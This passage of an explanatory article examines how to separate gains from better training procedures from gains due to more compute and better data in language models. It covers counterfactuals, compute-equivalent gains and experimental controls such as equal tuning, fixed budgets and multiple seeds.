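# Did the new training procedure cause the gain? Separating algorithmic progress from compute and data

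## What does it mean to say that a training procedure caused a gain?

AI models improve when developers use more computation for training, supply better data, or find better ways for models to learn from that data. Researchers call gains from better ways of learning algorithmic progress, and they try to measure how much of AI's improvement comes from it. This is difficult because developers rarely change one thing at a time.

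A pair of OpenAI models shows the difficulty. GPT-3, from 2020, answered 43.9% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which guessing would score 25%. That figure comes from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper that introduced the test. The small model gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores between 80.4% and 85.3%, depending on how long it reasons before it answers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Yet the two models took about the same amount of computation to train, as Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026), in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, points out. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

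More training computation therefore cannot explain a gap of some 40 points. But the training procedure may not account for all of it, because the models differed in several ways. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, on every piece of text. OpenAI built gpt-oss-20b as a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters on any given piece of text, in this case 3.6 billion of 20.9 billion. The training data grew from 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) to "trillions", with a focus on science, mathematics, code and general knowledge. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to teach the newer model to reason step by step. The test conditions also differed. GPT-3 was given up to five sample questions with answers and had to reply at once, while gpt-oss-20b could work through each problem first.

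### Compute, data, procedure and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For most language models, six operations per parameter per training token is a good estimate, with two to compute a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 had 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, reports the same total.

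We can estimate gpt-oss-20b's compute from its training time. OpenAI's larger sister model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, and the 20b model took almost ten times fewer, or a little over 210,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of that peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models. That gives between 2.3 and 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a range that includes GPT-3's total. The figure would double if OpenAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic, and it may exclude reinforcement learning, because the model card gives the chip hours in its account of pretraining. So "the same compute" is accurate to within a factor of about two.

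Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training is everything after that, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers.

The training procedure is everything that determines how a model learns from given data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" in much the same sense. There, the term covers the architecture (the design of the network), the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters), the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are as training goes on), and the division of compute between a larger model and more text. That division overlaps with data because it determines how many tokens the model is trained on. A workable convention is to count the choice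 of how much text to use as procedure, and the content and quality of the text as data.

Two models from Google's DeepMind show how much that division can matter. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.34 trillion. Their training compute was nearly equal. The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.46 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.63 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points more than Gopher. The case for crediting the training procedure with the gain is far stronger here than for gpt-oss-20b, because the two models are close in age, come from one developer and differ mainly in one known respect.

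Test scores are a coarse instrument, and researchers who study training mostly work with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of one in ten, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3. A perfect prediction would give zero. The average over many tokens falls in a regular way as compute grows, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. A common simple form is

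L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a and b are constants that the researcher estimates from a series of training runs. E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The remainder is the reducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues take E to be 1.9 in their experiments, so a model with a loss of 2.9 would have a reducible loss of 1.0. If b were 0.05, ten times more compute would cut that by about 11%. A better procedure lowers the whole curve or makes it steeper. Researchers often express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, the number of times more compute the old procedure needs to match the new one.

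### The outcome that nobody observed

To say that a procedure caused a gain is to compare two outcomes: performance with the procedure and performance without it. Write Y(P, C, D) for the performance of a model trained with procedure P, compute C and data D. If a developer trains with a new procedure, the effect of that procedure is

Y(new, C, D) − Y(old, C, D)

The developer observes the term on the left. The term on the right belongs to a model that the developer usually never trained.

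In the OpenAI example, the missing number is the score that the 2020 procedure would have achieved with the data OpenAI used for gpt-oss-20b. The effect of the newer procedure depends on that score. GPT-3's 43.9% is not the missing number, because GPT-3 was trained with the data of 2020. The missing score could be anywhere from slightly above GPT-3's to most of the way to the newer model's. Data is a confounder here because it changed along with the procedure and also affects the result.

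Studying more published models does not remove the problem if the same things keep changing together. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI studied 231 language models and still concluded that the contributions of better algorithms and larger compute were hard to separate, because the two had arrived so closely together. Ho points out in a later essay that such records do not show, for example, what would have happened if someone had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its time.

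Researchers who trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples face the same obstacle. They claim that a model trained without those examples would not behave that way, and the direct check is to remove the examples and train again. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes this check as prohibitively expensive for large models and introduces an artificial benchmark with answers known in advance. For training procedures, the nearest equivalent is to train small models with the old and new procedures and hope that the difference carries over to large ones.

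### Three meanings of "without it"

The formula above keeps compute and data fixed and changes only the procedure. That is one reasonable reading of "without the new procedure", but people who argue about the causes of AI progress often mean something different by the phrase.

- **Fixed inputs.** The developer uses the old procedure with exactly the same compute and the same data.
- **Fixed budget.** The developer uses the old procedure and has the same money, but spends it in whatever way suits the old procedure best.
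- **Historical.** The developer, or the field as a whole, does what it would really have done if the new procedure had not been available.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory has $10 million and a new procedure that handles messy text well. It spends everything on compute, trains on raw web pages and gets a model that scores 70 on some test. With the old procedure, the same compute and the same raw pages, the model would have scored 50. But a laboratory with only the old procedure wouldn't have trained on raw pages. It would have spent $1 million on cleaning the text and $9 million on compute, and scored 68. Suppose also that a rival published a different method for handling messy text in the same month. If the laboratory's own procedure had failed, it would have adopted the rival's and scored 70.

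| Counterfactual | What the laboratory does instead | Score | Effect of the new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | Old procedure, same raw text, same compute | 50 | 20 points |
| Fixed budget | Old procedure, cleaned text, slightly less compute | 68 | 2 points |
| Historical | Rival's procedure, raw text, same compute | 70 | None |

All the numbers in the last column are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether the new component works on this text should look at the 20 points. The laboratory should look at the 2 points if it is deciding whether the procedure was worth developing and knows of no rival method on the way. For a historian of the field, the procedure made no difference to how good this model was.

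The fixed-budget effect cannot exceed the fixed-inputs effect if the developer could still have afforded the original mix of compute and data, because the best alternative use of the money is at least as good as keeping that mix. The historical effect has no such limit. It is zero in the invented case because a substitute was available, but it can also exceed both of the other effects. A laboratory with only a weak procedure might have decided that a large training run was not worth paying for, so it would have had less compute as well as a worse procedure.

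Published comparisons do not always fit under one heading. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. They tuned the learning rate for each architecture and used the best split of compute between model size and data for each, so the comparison is close to a fixed-budget one. They also switched off dropout, a safeguard against memorising a small data set, because it hurt the LSTM when text was plentiful. Their LSTM may therefore be better than those practitioners would have trained at the time.

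Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much developers gained historically by moving from an earlier rule for dividing compute, which put less of any increase into data, to the one behind Chinchilla. The estimate assumes that developers had been following the earlier rule. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer used, so Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is not causal evidence.

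The historical effect of a discovery can also be to make a gain arrive sooner. If another group would have found the same improvement eight months later, the discovery brought the gain forward by eight months but had no lasting effect on performance. "The gain would have been smaller or later" covers both possibilities, so anyone making a causal claim should specify whether the discovery made the gain larger or earlier.

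### Algorithmic progress and software progress

Much of the published disagreement arises because people count different things. In the strict sense, algorithmic progress means gains from better training procedures with the data held fixed, while software progress also includes gains from better data. Many published estimates of algorithmic progress measure software progress. Epoch AI's overview page, *AI software progress*, lists algorithms, data quality and training techniques as sources of the savings in compute, and adds that these savings are "often called algorithmic progress". Ho now considers the name something of a misnomer. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, objects to it more strongly, arguing that better data has mattered far more than most recent changes to procedures.

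Ho's own use of the GPT-3 comparison shows how easily algorithmic progress is confused with software progress. From the scores of earlier GPT models and gpt-oss-20b, he derives what he calls a rate of algorithmic improvement: the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. Over the five years and a few months between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, that compounds to a factor of about 40 to 4,000. Since the data improved too, this is a rate of software progress, and the training procedure's share of it could be large or small.

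A second example gives rough numbers for the distinction. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a low-cost training project, matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a reduction by a factor of about 600. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) splits that factor into 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for code that makes fuller use of the chips, and 8 for better data. The essay, written by a non-specialist, offers the split only as a plausibility check. If it were right, algorithmic progress would be 5-fold and software progress 40-fold. Neither would include the factor of 2.5, because faster code makes each operation cheaper without changing the number of operations.

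### Why forecasters need the answer

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether future gains will depend more on compute or on better algorithms, and how each affects the other. The answer matters to forecasters because the two have different limits. Compute depends on chips, electricity and money. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, a pace that requires continued funding. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that one part of that compute, post-training, had been growing much faster than pretraining but could not do so for much more than another year, because it would soon make up most of the budget.

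Data has to come from people, the web or other models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software ever faster without much more compute. They write that this scenario could be less likely if most past software progress turned out to come from better data.

Developing new procedures takes researchers and experiments, and the experiments may need little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. He concluded that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his estimate covers only the compute needed to find an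 improvement, not the compute needed to benefit from it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest improvements they studied save more compute as training runs grow, so a cap could still remove much of the benefit of new procedures even if researchers could keep inventing them.

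## How is a gain measured as saved compute?

Gains from better training are hard to compare because they come in different units. One new procedure may lower a model's loss from 2.90 to 2.83, while another adds three points on a mathematics test. Researchers put such gains on one scale by converting them into compute-equivalent gains. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019.

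Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) set out the calculation in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers train one model the old way and another the new way, each with compute C. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to match the new model, and divide C′ by C. Both models must make the best use of their compute, because a wasteful old run makes the new procedure look better than it is.

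Gundlach and colleagues write the gain as a function f. If A is the old procedure and A′ the new one, then

A′ with compute C/f(C) matches A with compute C

Suppose the old procedure needs 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10²¹. Then f, the ratio of the two, is 3. The full notation is f(C) because the gain can change with the amount of compute, but f is constant in the examples below unless otherwise noted.

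### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. In the example, the new procedure's 2 × 10²¹ FLOP count as 6 × 10²¹, because the old procedure would need that much to match its performance. Effective compute is relative to a reference procedure, here the old one.

Because the factors multiply, a developer who quadruples training compute and adopts a procedure with a gain of 2 has eight times as much effective compute. Gains within a procedure also multiply. *Algorithmic progress in language models* divides effective compute into effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is roughly six times the product of parameters and tokens, so a procedure that makes each parameter worth two and each token worth three multiplies effective compute by 2 × 3, or 6.

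Forecasters like the measure because it puts chips and software on one scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses H for the FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware provides and S for the number of effective FLOP that each actual FLOP is worth. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/(H·S), so doubling either H or S halves the price. Unlike better hardware, better software also raises the effective compute of chips the developer already owns. *GATE* lists as a limitation that effective compute reduces all algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

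### Why a small fall in loss can equal a doubling of compute

Suppose that the old procedure's reducible loss R falls as compute to the power −0.1, and that a new procedure lowers it by 6.7% at every scale:

R_old(C) = a · C^(−0.1)

R_new(C) = 0.933 · a · C^(−0.1)

The old procedure needs f times as much compute to match the new one, so

a · (f · C)^(−0.1) = 0.933 · a · C^(−0.1)

Both a and C cancel. That leaves f^(−0.1) = 0.933, and therefore

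f = (1/0.933)^10 ≈ 2.0

The new procedure lowers the loss as much as doubling compute would. The percentage drop is smaller for the total loss than for the reducible loss. If the irreducible loss is 1.9 and the old model's total loss is 2.9, the new model's total loss is 2.833, only 2.3% lower.

For a fractional fall r and an exponent b, the general formula is f = (1/(1 − r))^(1/b). The exponent strongly affects f because the formula raises 1/(1 − r) to the power 1/b. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.093 for a modern Transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. They also cite 0.154 from the Chinchilla paper, which used a different tokenizer and different data. The table applies each exponent to the same two improvements, assuming the old and new procedures share that exponent.

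| Exponent b | Where it comes from | f if reducible loss falls by 6.7% | f if reducible loss falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.154 | Chinchilla paper | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.100 | Example above | 2.0 | 9.3 |
| 0.093 | Gundlach and colleagues, Transformer | 2.1 | 11 |
| 0.067 | Gundlach and colleagues, LSTM | 2.8 | 28 |

Small errors in the loss also change f substantially. If the new model's true loss in the example were 2.853, f would be 1.6, and if it were 2.813, f would be 2.5.

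According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies find an exponent close to 0.05 when they fit a power law without subtracting the irreducible loss. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), the study behind the earlier rule for dividing compute, found 0.050, for example. This exponent describes the total loss, so it should be paired with the 2.3% fall, which gives f ≈ 1.6. Combining it with the 6.7% fall would give 4, twice the correct answer.

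### The answer depends on the yardstick

A researcher can measure how much compute the old procedure needs to match the new one's loss or its score on a test, and the two amounts are often very different.

Loss on a fixed text works well if the models share their training data and their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* what goes wrong when tokenizers differ. An untrained model that gives every token the same probability has a loss equal to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size. That loss is 10.8 with the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's tokenizer and 6.9 with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, so the model with the smaller vocabulary looks far better although neither has learned anything.

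The usual correction is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which is the same for every tokenizer. But Schaeffer and Koyejo found that vocabulary size affects this measure, bits per byte, even before training. On English web text, untrained models score best when the vocabulary has about 24,000 tokens. They also prove that no measure can have all three desirable properties: only perfect predictions get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained models tie.

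Bits per byte predicted test scores poorly when Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation ranged from +0.02 on a grammar test to −0.30 on a mathematics test, where a reliable measure would give a value near −1. Noise explains part of this, since scores varied little more between tokenizers than between repeated runs, but the grammar test had the least noisy scores and the weakest correlation. A tokenizer could therefore produce a large compute-equivalent gain in bits per byte without making the model better at anything. Gundlach and colleagues left tokenizers out of their main total because the estimates were too uncertain, although they cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%.

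Losses are also hard to compare when the training data changes. Some kinds of text are more predictable than others, so *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) gives each dataset its own irreducible loss. Testing every model on the same text helps, but it favours models whose training data resembled that text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and tokenizer and found that their pretraining data substantially changed how loss on one text related to loss on another. A comparison that involves new data therefore needs to test what the models can do.

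The estimated gain also depends on the test. Davidson and colleagues studied InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 times for following instructions, more than 130 times on some other language tests, and none on many tests. They worked from published results and often could give only a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a small model that can use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20 times. Davidson and colleagues don't place high confidence in any single estimate, but measurement error alone can't explain a range from no gain to a gain of thousands of times.

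Even on a single test, the measured gain depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) argues that Hernandez and Brown's method tends to underestimate progress because AlexNet's accuracy is a low target. Developers can also train models to do well on popular tests without making them much better at anything else. That would inflate the measured gain, though Ho, in his essay for Epoch AI, guesses that the effect is modest because models generalise to some extent.

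A general capability index averages out some of these quirks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their formula is

score = σ(α · (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%, and α depends on how widely the difficulty of a test's questions varies. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The fit places models on a common scale even if they never took the same test: GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. These units are arbitrary, so the index yields a compute-equivalent gain only after someone has estimated how far extra compute would have moved the old procedure along the scale.

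The index also depends on the assumption that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. They found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on a test with images. A procedure that improved only coding would produce a moderate gain on the index, a large one on coding tests and none elsewhere.

Loss is usually the best measure for a new optimizer, because the data and tokenizer can stay fixed and even small differences are visible. Tests or an index are noisy but more informative when the data changes or the models are several years apart. Forethought notes that nobody cares about pretraining loss for its own sake, but also that no study has yet produced a clean function from compute to compute-equivalent gain for performance on real tasks.

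### What counts as compute?

A compute-equivalent gain normally counts only the arithmetic in the final training run. Including several other resources can make a procedure look much better or worse.

**Time.** *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster way to calculate attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the others. The standard method writes a large table of these relations to the chip's main memory and then reads it back. FlashAttention gets mathematically the same result by working through the table in small blocks in faster memory and recalculating some values instead of storing them. In one test on a version of GPT-2, the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

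Training GPT-2 as a whole became about three times faster. The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token does not change, because the model and the text are the same. So the compute-equivalent gain is 1 in nominal FLOP and about 3 in chip time. Conversely, Dao and colleagues point out that many approximate attention methods greatly reduced the number of operations but did not run any faster.

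Developers often train a small model for far longer than is efficient because it will cost less to run. The formula from the Chinchilla paper, with the constants that Gundlach and colleagues use, predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens reaches about the same loss as one with 26 billion parameters and 2.3 trillion tokens. The small model takes twice as much training compute, so its compute-equivalent gain is about 0.5. But it needs less than a third of the compute for every token it later reads or writes, so a company with many users could easily use less compute overall.

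Other techniques save training compute but use more compute when the model runs. Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test from generating 100 answers and having a second model choose the best, but each final answer took 200 times as much compute. They therefore list the compute needed to run a model separately from the gain, which is especially important for models that reason at length.

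**Synthetic data and teacher models.** A developer can use one model to write training data for another, or train a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an example in Ho's essay for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. That suggests a gain of about 33-fold. If we add the compute for training BERT, the total is 103% and the saving disappears. The right figure is 3% if BERT would have existed anyway, but 103% if the developer has to train it first.

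**Failed experiments.** Suppose a laboratory finds a procedure that halves the compute for a training run from 10²⁵ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁴, after experiments that used 2 × 10²⁴ and mostly failed. The compute-equivalent gain is 2, which is the right number for predicting how much compute the next model will need. But after subtracting the compute used in experiments, the laboratory saves only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the first run. Anyone judging whether the research was worthwhile should count both the failed experiments and the savings on later runs.

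### When the old procedure never reaches the target

Sometimes there is no C′ to put in the ratio. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited every model to the same 200 million tokens of web text and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited compute. With standard methods, larger models eventually got worse because they fitted the training text too closely. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values fixed this, and the loss then followed the curve

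L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this curve, a loss of 3.44 takes about 5 billion parameters and a loss of 3.431 takes about 46 billion. No model size reaches 3.43. Yet Kim and colleagues got below that level by training just three models of 300 million parameters and averaging their predictions. Measured against the single-model procedure, the compute-equivalent gain is infinite or, as Gundlach and colleagues prefer, undefined.

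The limit of 3.43 is extrapolated from four model sizes, and Kim and colleagues found that such limits shifted by up to 0.02 between repeated runs. But their estimate for an unlimited number of averaged models is 0.16 lower, at 3.27, and that gap is far larger than the variation between runs. They express the benefit as a saving in data rather than compute. The standard procedure cannot match their best combination of methods with the same amount of text, but it would with 5.17 times more.

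Researchers can avoid undefined ratios by choosing an easier target. Gundlach and colleagues compared individual components at a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached. This comparison leaves out any advantage that appears only at lower losses.

Memory and time can also limit a method, and a ratio of FLOP does not measure either. With FlashAttention, Dao and colleagues trained the first Transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a yes-or-no test with sequences of about 16,000 tokens. The model answered 61.4% correctly. Standard attention calculates the same function, so in principle it could have done equally well with a similar number of operations. But its tables of relations between tokens grow with the square of the sequence length, and at 16,000 tokens each table has more than 250 million entries, which made the memory and time required an obstacle.

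### Procedures that make larger training runs possible

Training runs tend to fail as they get larger. The corrections to the parameters can become enormous or shrink to almost nothing, memory can run out, and chips can spend so long exchanging data that the run becomes impractically slow. Researchers have responded with more stable network designs, better starting values for the parameters, and software that divides a model among thousands of chips. There is a good argument that much research on models mattered mainly for making large amounts of compute usable, and only secondarily for saving it.

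The compute-equivalent gain can miss this contribution entirely. For example, an old procedure might work only up to 10²³ FLOP, while a new one is no more efficient but works up to 10²⁵. f is 1 wherever both work. But the new procedure lets the developer use 100 times more compute, which lowers the reducible loss by 37% if the exponent is 0.1. Standard accounting would credit the whole improvement to compute, although it could not have happened without the new procedure.

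Some of the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested fit this description. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5% in efficiency, and a newer normalisation method, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a manageable range, saved only about 9% over its predecessor. But they say such changes make training materially more stable and reliable. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so they could not test how the older methods perform in a run thousands of times larger.

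Nobody has measured how much of past progress came about this way. To find out, someone would have to attempt a very large run with an old procedure and try hard to fix it when it failed. If smaller learning rates or extra memory were enough, the old procedure would work at that scale, only less efficiently, and the new one would have an ordinary compute-equivalent gain.

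## How does a controlled experiment isolate a procedure's effect?

At small scale, researchers have enough compute to train one model with the old procedure and another with the new one, then compare them. The hard part is keeping everything else the same. Many published gains have shrunk or disappeared when researchers repeated the comparison with better controls.

Training text, tokenizer and test text are easy to hold fixed. Compute is harder, because a new method can use it in places that a simple count misses. *No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) tested RHO loss, a method meant to restrict training to useful text. At each step, the program calculates the loss on ten times as many examples as it needs, then trains on those from which the model seems to have the most left to learn. After the same number of training steps, a small BERT-type language model had a loss of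 2.19 with RHO loss and 2.21 with ordinary training, but choosing the examples made the run take 5.3 times as long. When both methods ran for the same amount of time, RHO loss had no advantage.

### Tuning both sides

Every procedure has settings, called hyperparameters, that the researcher must choose before training. Examples are the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments) and weight decay (which steadily shrinks the parameters towards zero). People who invent a procedure naturally look for settings that suit it. If they take the old procedure's settings from an earlier paper, they are comparing a tuned procedure with an untuned one, and they will mistake the benefit of tuning for an effect of the new procedure.

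This happened to the LSTM before the Transformer replaced it. By 2017, several newer designs had beaten it on standard tests of language modelling. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared it again with two of them, the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, an architecture that a computer search had picked from thousands of candidates. They tuned all three with the same automatic program, which needed about 1,500 trials for a typical model. The table gives the perplexity of models with 24 to 28 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

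| Architecture | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from the worst of the three to the best after tuning. A tuned LSTM with 10 million parameters (59.6) also beat the published result for a NAS model with 54 million (62.4). Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their set-up favoured the LSTM, but they thought it more likely that the inventors of the Recurrent Highway Network had already tuned their design well, which left less to gain.

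Each dataset needs its own tuning. An LSTM with the settings for the Penn Treebank had a perplexity of 76.3 on a second text dataset, Wikitext-2. Tuning on Wikitext-2 lowered it to 65.9, an improvement larger than the gap between any two of the tuned architectures of that size.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes to the Transformer on one model of about 220 million parameters, using the same code and training recipe throughout. Most of the reported gains either vanished or were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. One explanation they considered is that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors first tried them.

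Using the same settings for both procedures keeps the old one from being tuned less carefully than the new one, but it can be unfair to the new one. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best weight decay is about 0.1 for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and about 0.6 for Lion, a rival. Any single value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. A fair experiment therefore tunes both procedures with equal effort and lets their settings differ.

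Tuning can account for an entire claimed gain. Several papers on new optimizers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe and reported that the new optimizers trained twice as fast. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe, for a model with 100 million parameters, and AdamW itself became up to twice as fast.

### Comparing finished runs

The learning rate usually starts high and falls to almost zero by the end of training. While it is high, large parameter updates keep the loss above what the model could achieve, so much of the improvement comes late, as the updates shrink. A model halfway through a long schedule therefore looks worse than one that has completed a short schedule, even if the two procedures are equally good.

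Suppose both procedures reach a loss of 2.90 when the learning-rate schedule is set for 8 hours. A researcher uses an 8-hour schedule for the new procedure but reuses a 16-hour schedule for the old one. At hour 8, the new model has finished at 2.90, while the old one still has a high learning rate and a loss of 2.98. The old model passes 2.90 at hour 13 and ends at 2.83. The researcher divides 13 by 8 and reports a speed-up of 1.6, although the new procedure is no faster than the old one.

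Kaddour and colleagues found unfair comparisons of this kind in several of the papers whose methods they tested. They then ran six supposedly efficient methods against a baseline whose learning rate decayed fully within the same time limit. They tested two kinds of model with limits of 6, 12 and 24 hours on a single chip, and ran each test three times. With 24 hours of training, no method improved on the baseline's test performance.

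The shorter limits gave more mixed results. In layer stacking, the researcher trains a shallow network first, then copies its layers to make a deeper one and continues training. After 6 hours, stacking scored 38.9 on an instruction-following test, against 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours, stacking scored 38.9 and the baseline scored 39.5. A researcher who chose the time limit after seeing both results could have reported either a clear gain or a small loss, so researchers should fix the target, budget and test before the first run.

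The ranking of optimizers can also change during a run. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross several times as the learning rate fell, so they ranked optimizers only after training had finished.

### The best of many tries

Two runs of the same procedure do not end at exactly the same loss. The random seed, a number the researcher gives the program, determines the parameters' starting values and often the order of the text. Even with the same seed, chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Melis and colleagues retrained their best models and found that perplexity varied by about 0.4 on the Penn Treebank and 0.5 on Wikitext-2. Rounding alone produced almost as much variation as rounding and new seeds together. Melis and colleagues concluded that a gap between models had to be about 1.0 to be reliable.

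Random variation becomes a systematic error when researchers try many ideas and keep the best result. For example, a baseline might have an average loss of 2.90, of which 1.90 is irreducible, and a standard deviation of 0.01 between runs. A researcher tries a number of changes that have no effect, running each once. The next table shows the luckiest run's expected loss and the compute-equivalent gain it would imply with a scaling exponent of 0.1.

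| Useless changes tried | Expected loss of the best run | Apparent compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.900 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.888 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 2.881 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 2.875 | 1.29 |

A researcher who tries 20 useless changes can expect the best one to appear to save about a sixth of the compute. The researcher can correct for this by rerunning that change with new seeds and ignoring the run that made it the winner. The average of the new runs will return to 2.90. Giving the old procedure as many tries as the new one also helps, since both then have the same chance of a lucky run.

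Small real gains are hard to establish for the same reason. A change that saves 1% of compute lowers the loss in this example by 0.001, a tenth of the standard deviation. The researcher would need about 800 runs of each procedure to separate that difference from zero by two standard errors.

Melis and colleagues checked how much luck had improved their own results. The best models from the tuning program scored about one standard deviation better than the average of their reruns. If all 1,500 trials had used equally good settings, the best would have been more than three standard deviations better than average. Presumably most settings were clearly worse, so only a few had a chance of winning by luck.

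Researchers can also demand stronger evidence when they test more ideas. If they test 20 useless changes at the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, one will pass on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.25%. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) applies this correction to tests of 20 changes to the Transformer proposed since Narang's study. The models all had 1.2 billion parameters and used the same data, data order, tokenizer and optimizer recipe. Only two changes passed the corrected threshold.

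One of those two then failed in a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, where its loss became undefined between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three runs with different seeds. It probably did succeed at 1.2 billion parameters, but it was unusable at 3 billion, and running more seeds at the smaller size would not have revealed that.

### How much faster are the newer optimizers?

Optimizers are a good test of these controls because a researcher can replace one without changing the model or the text. AdamW scales the adjustment to each parameter separately. Some newer optimizers, including Muon, Soap and Kron, treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and transform the whole adjustment at once. Most published claims for new optimizers are that they are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

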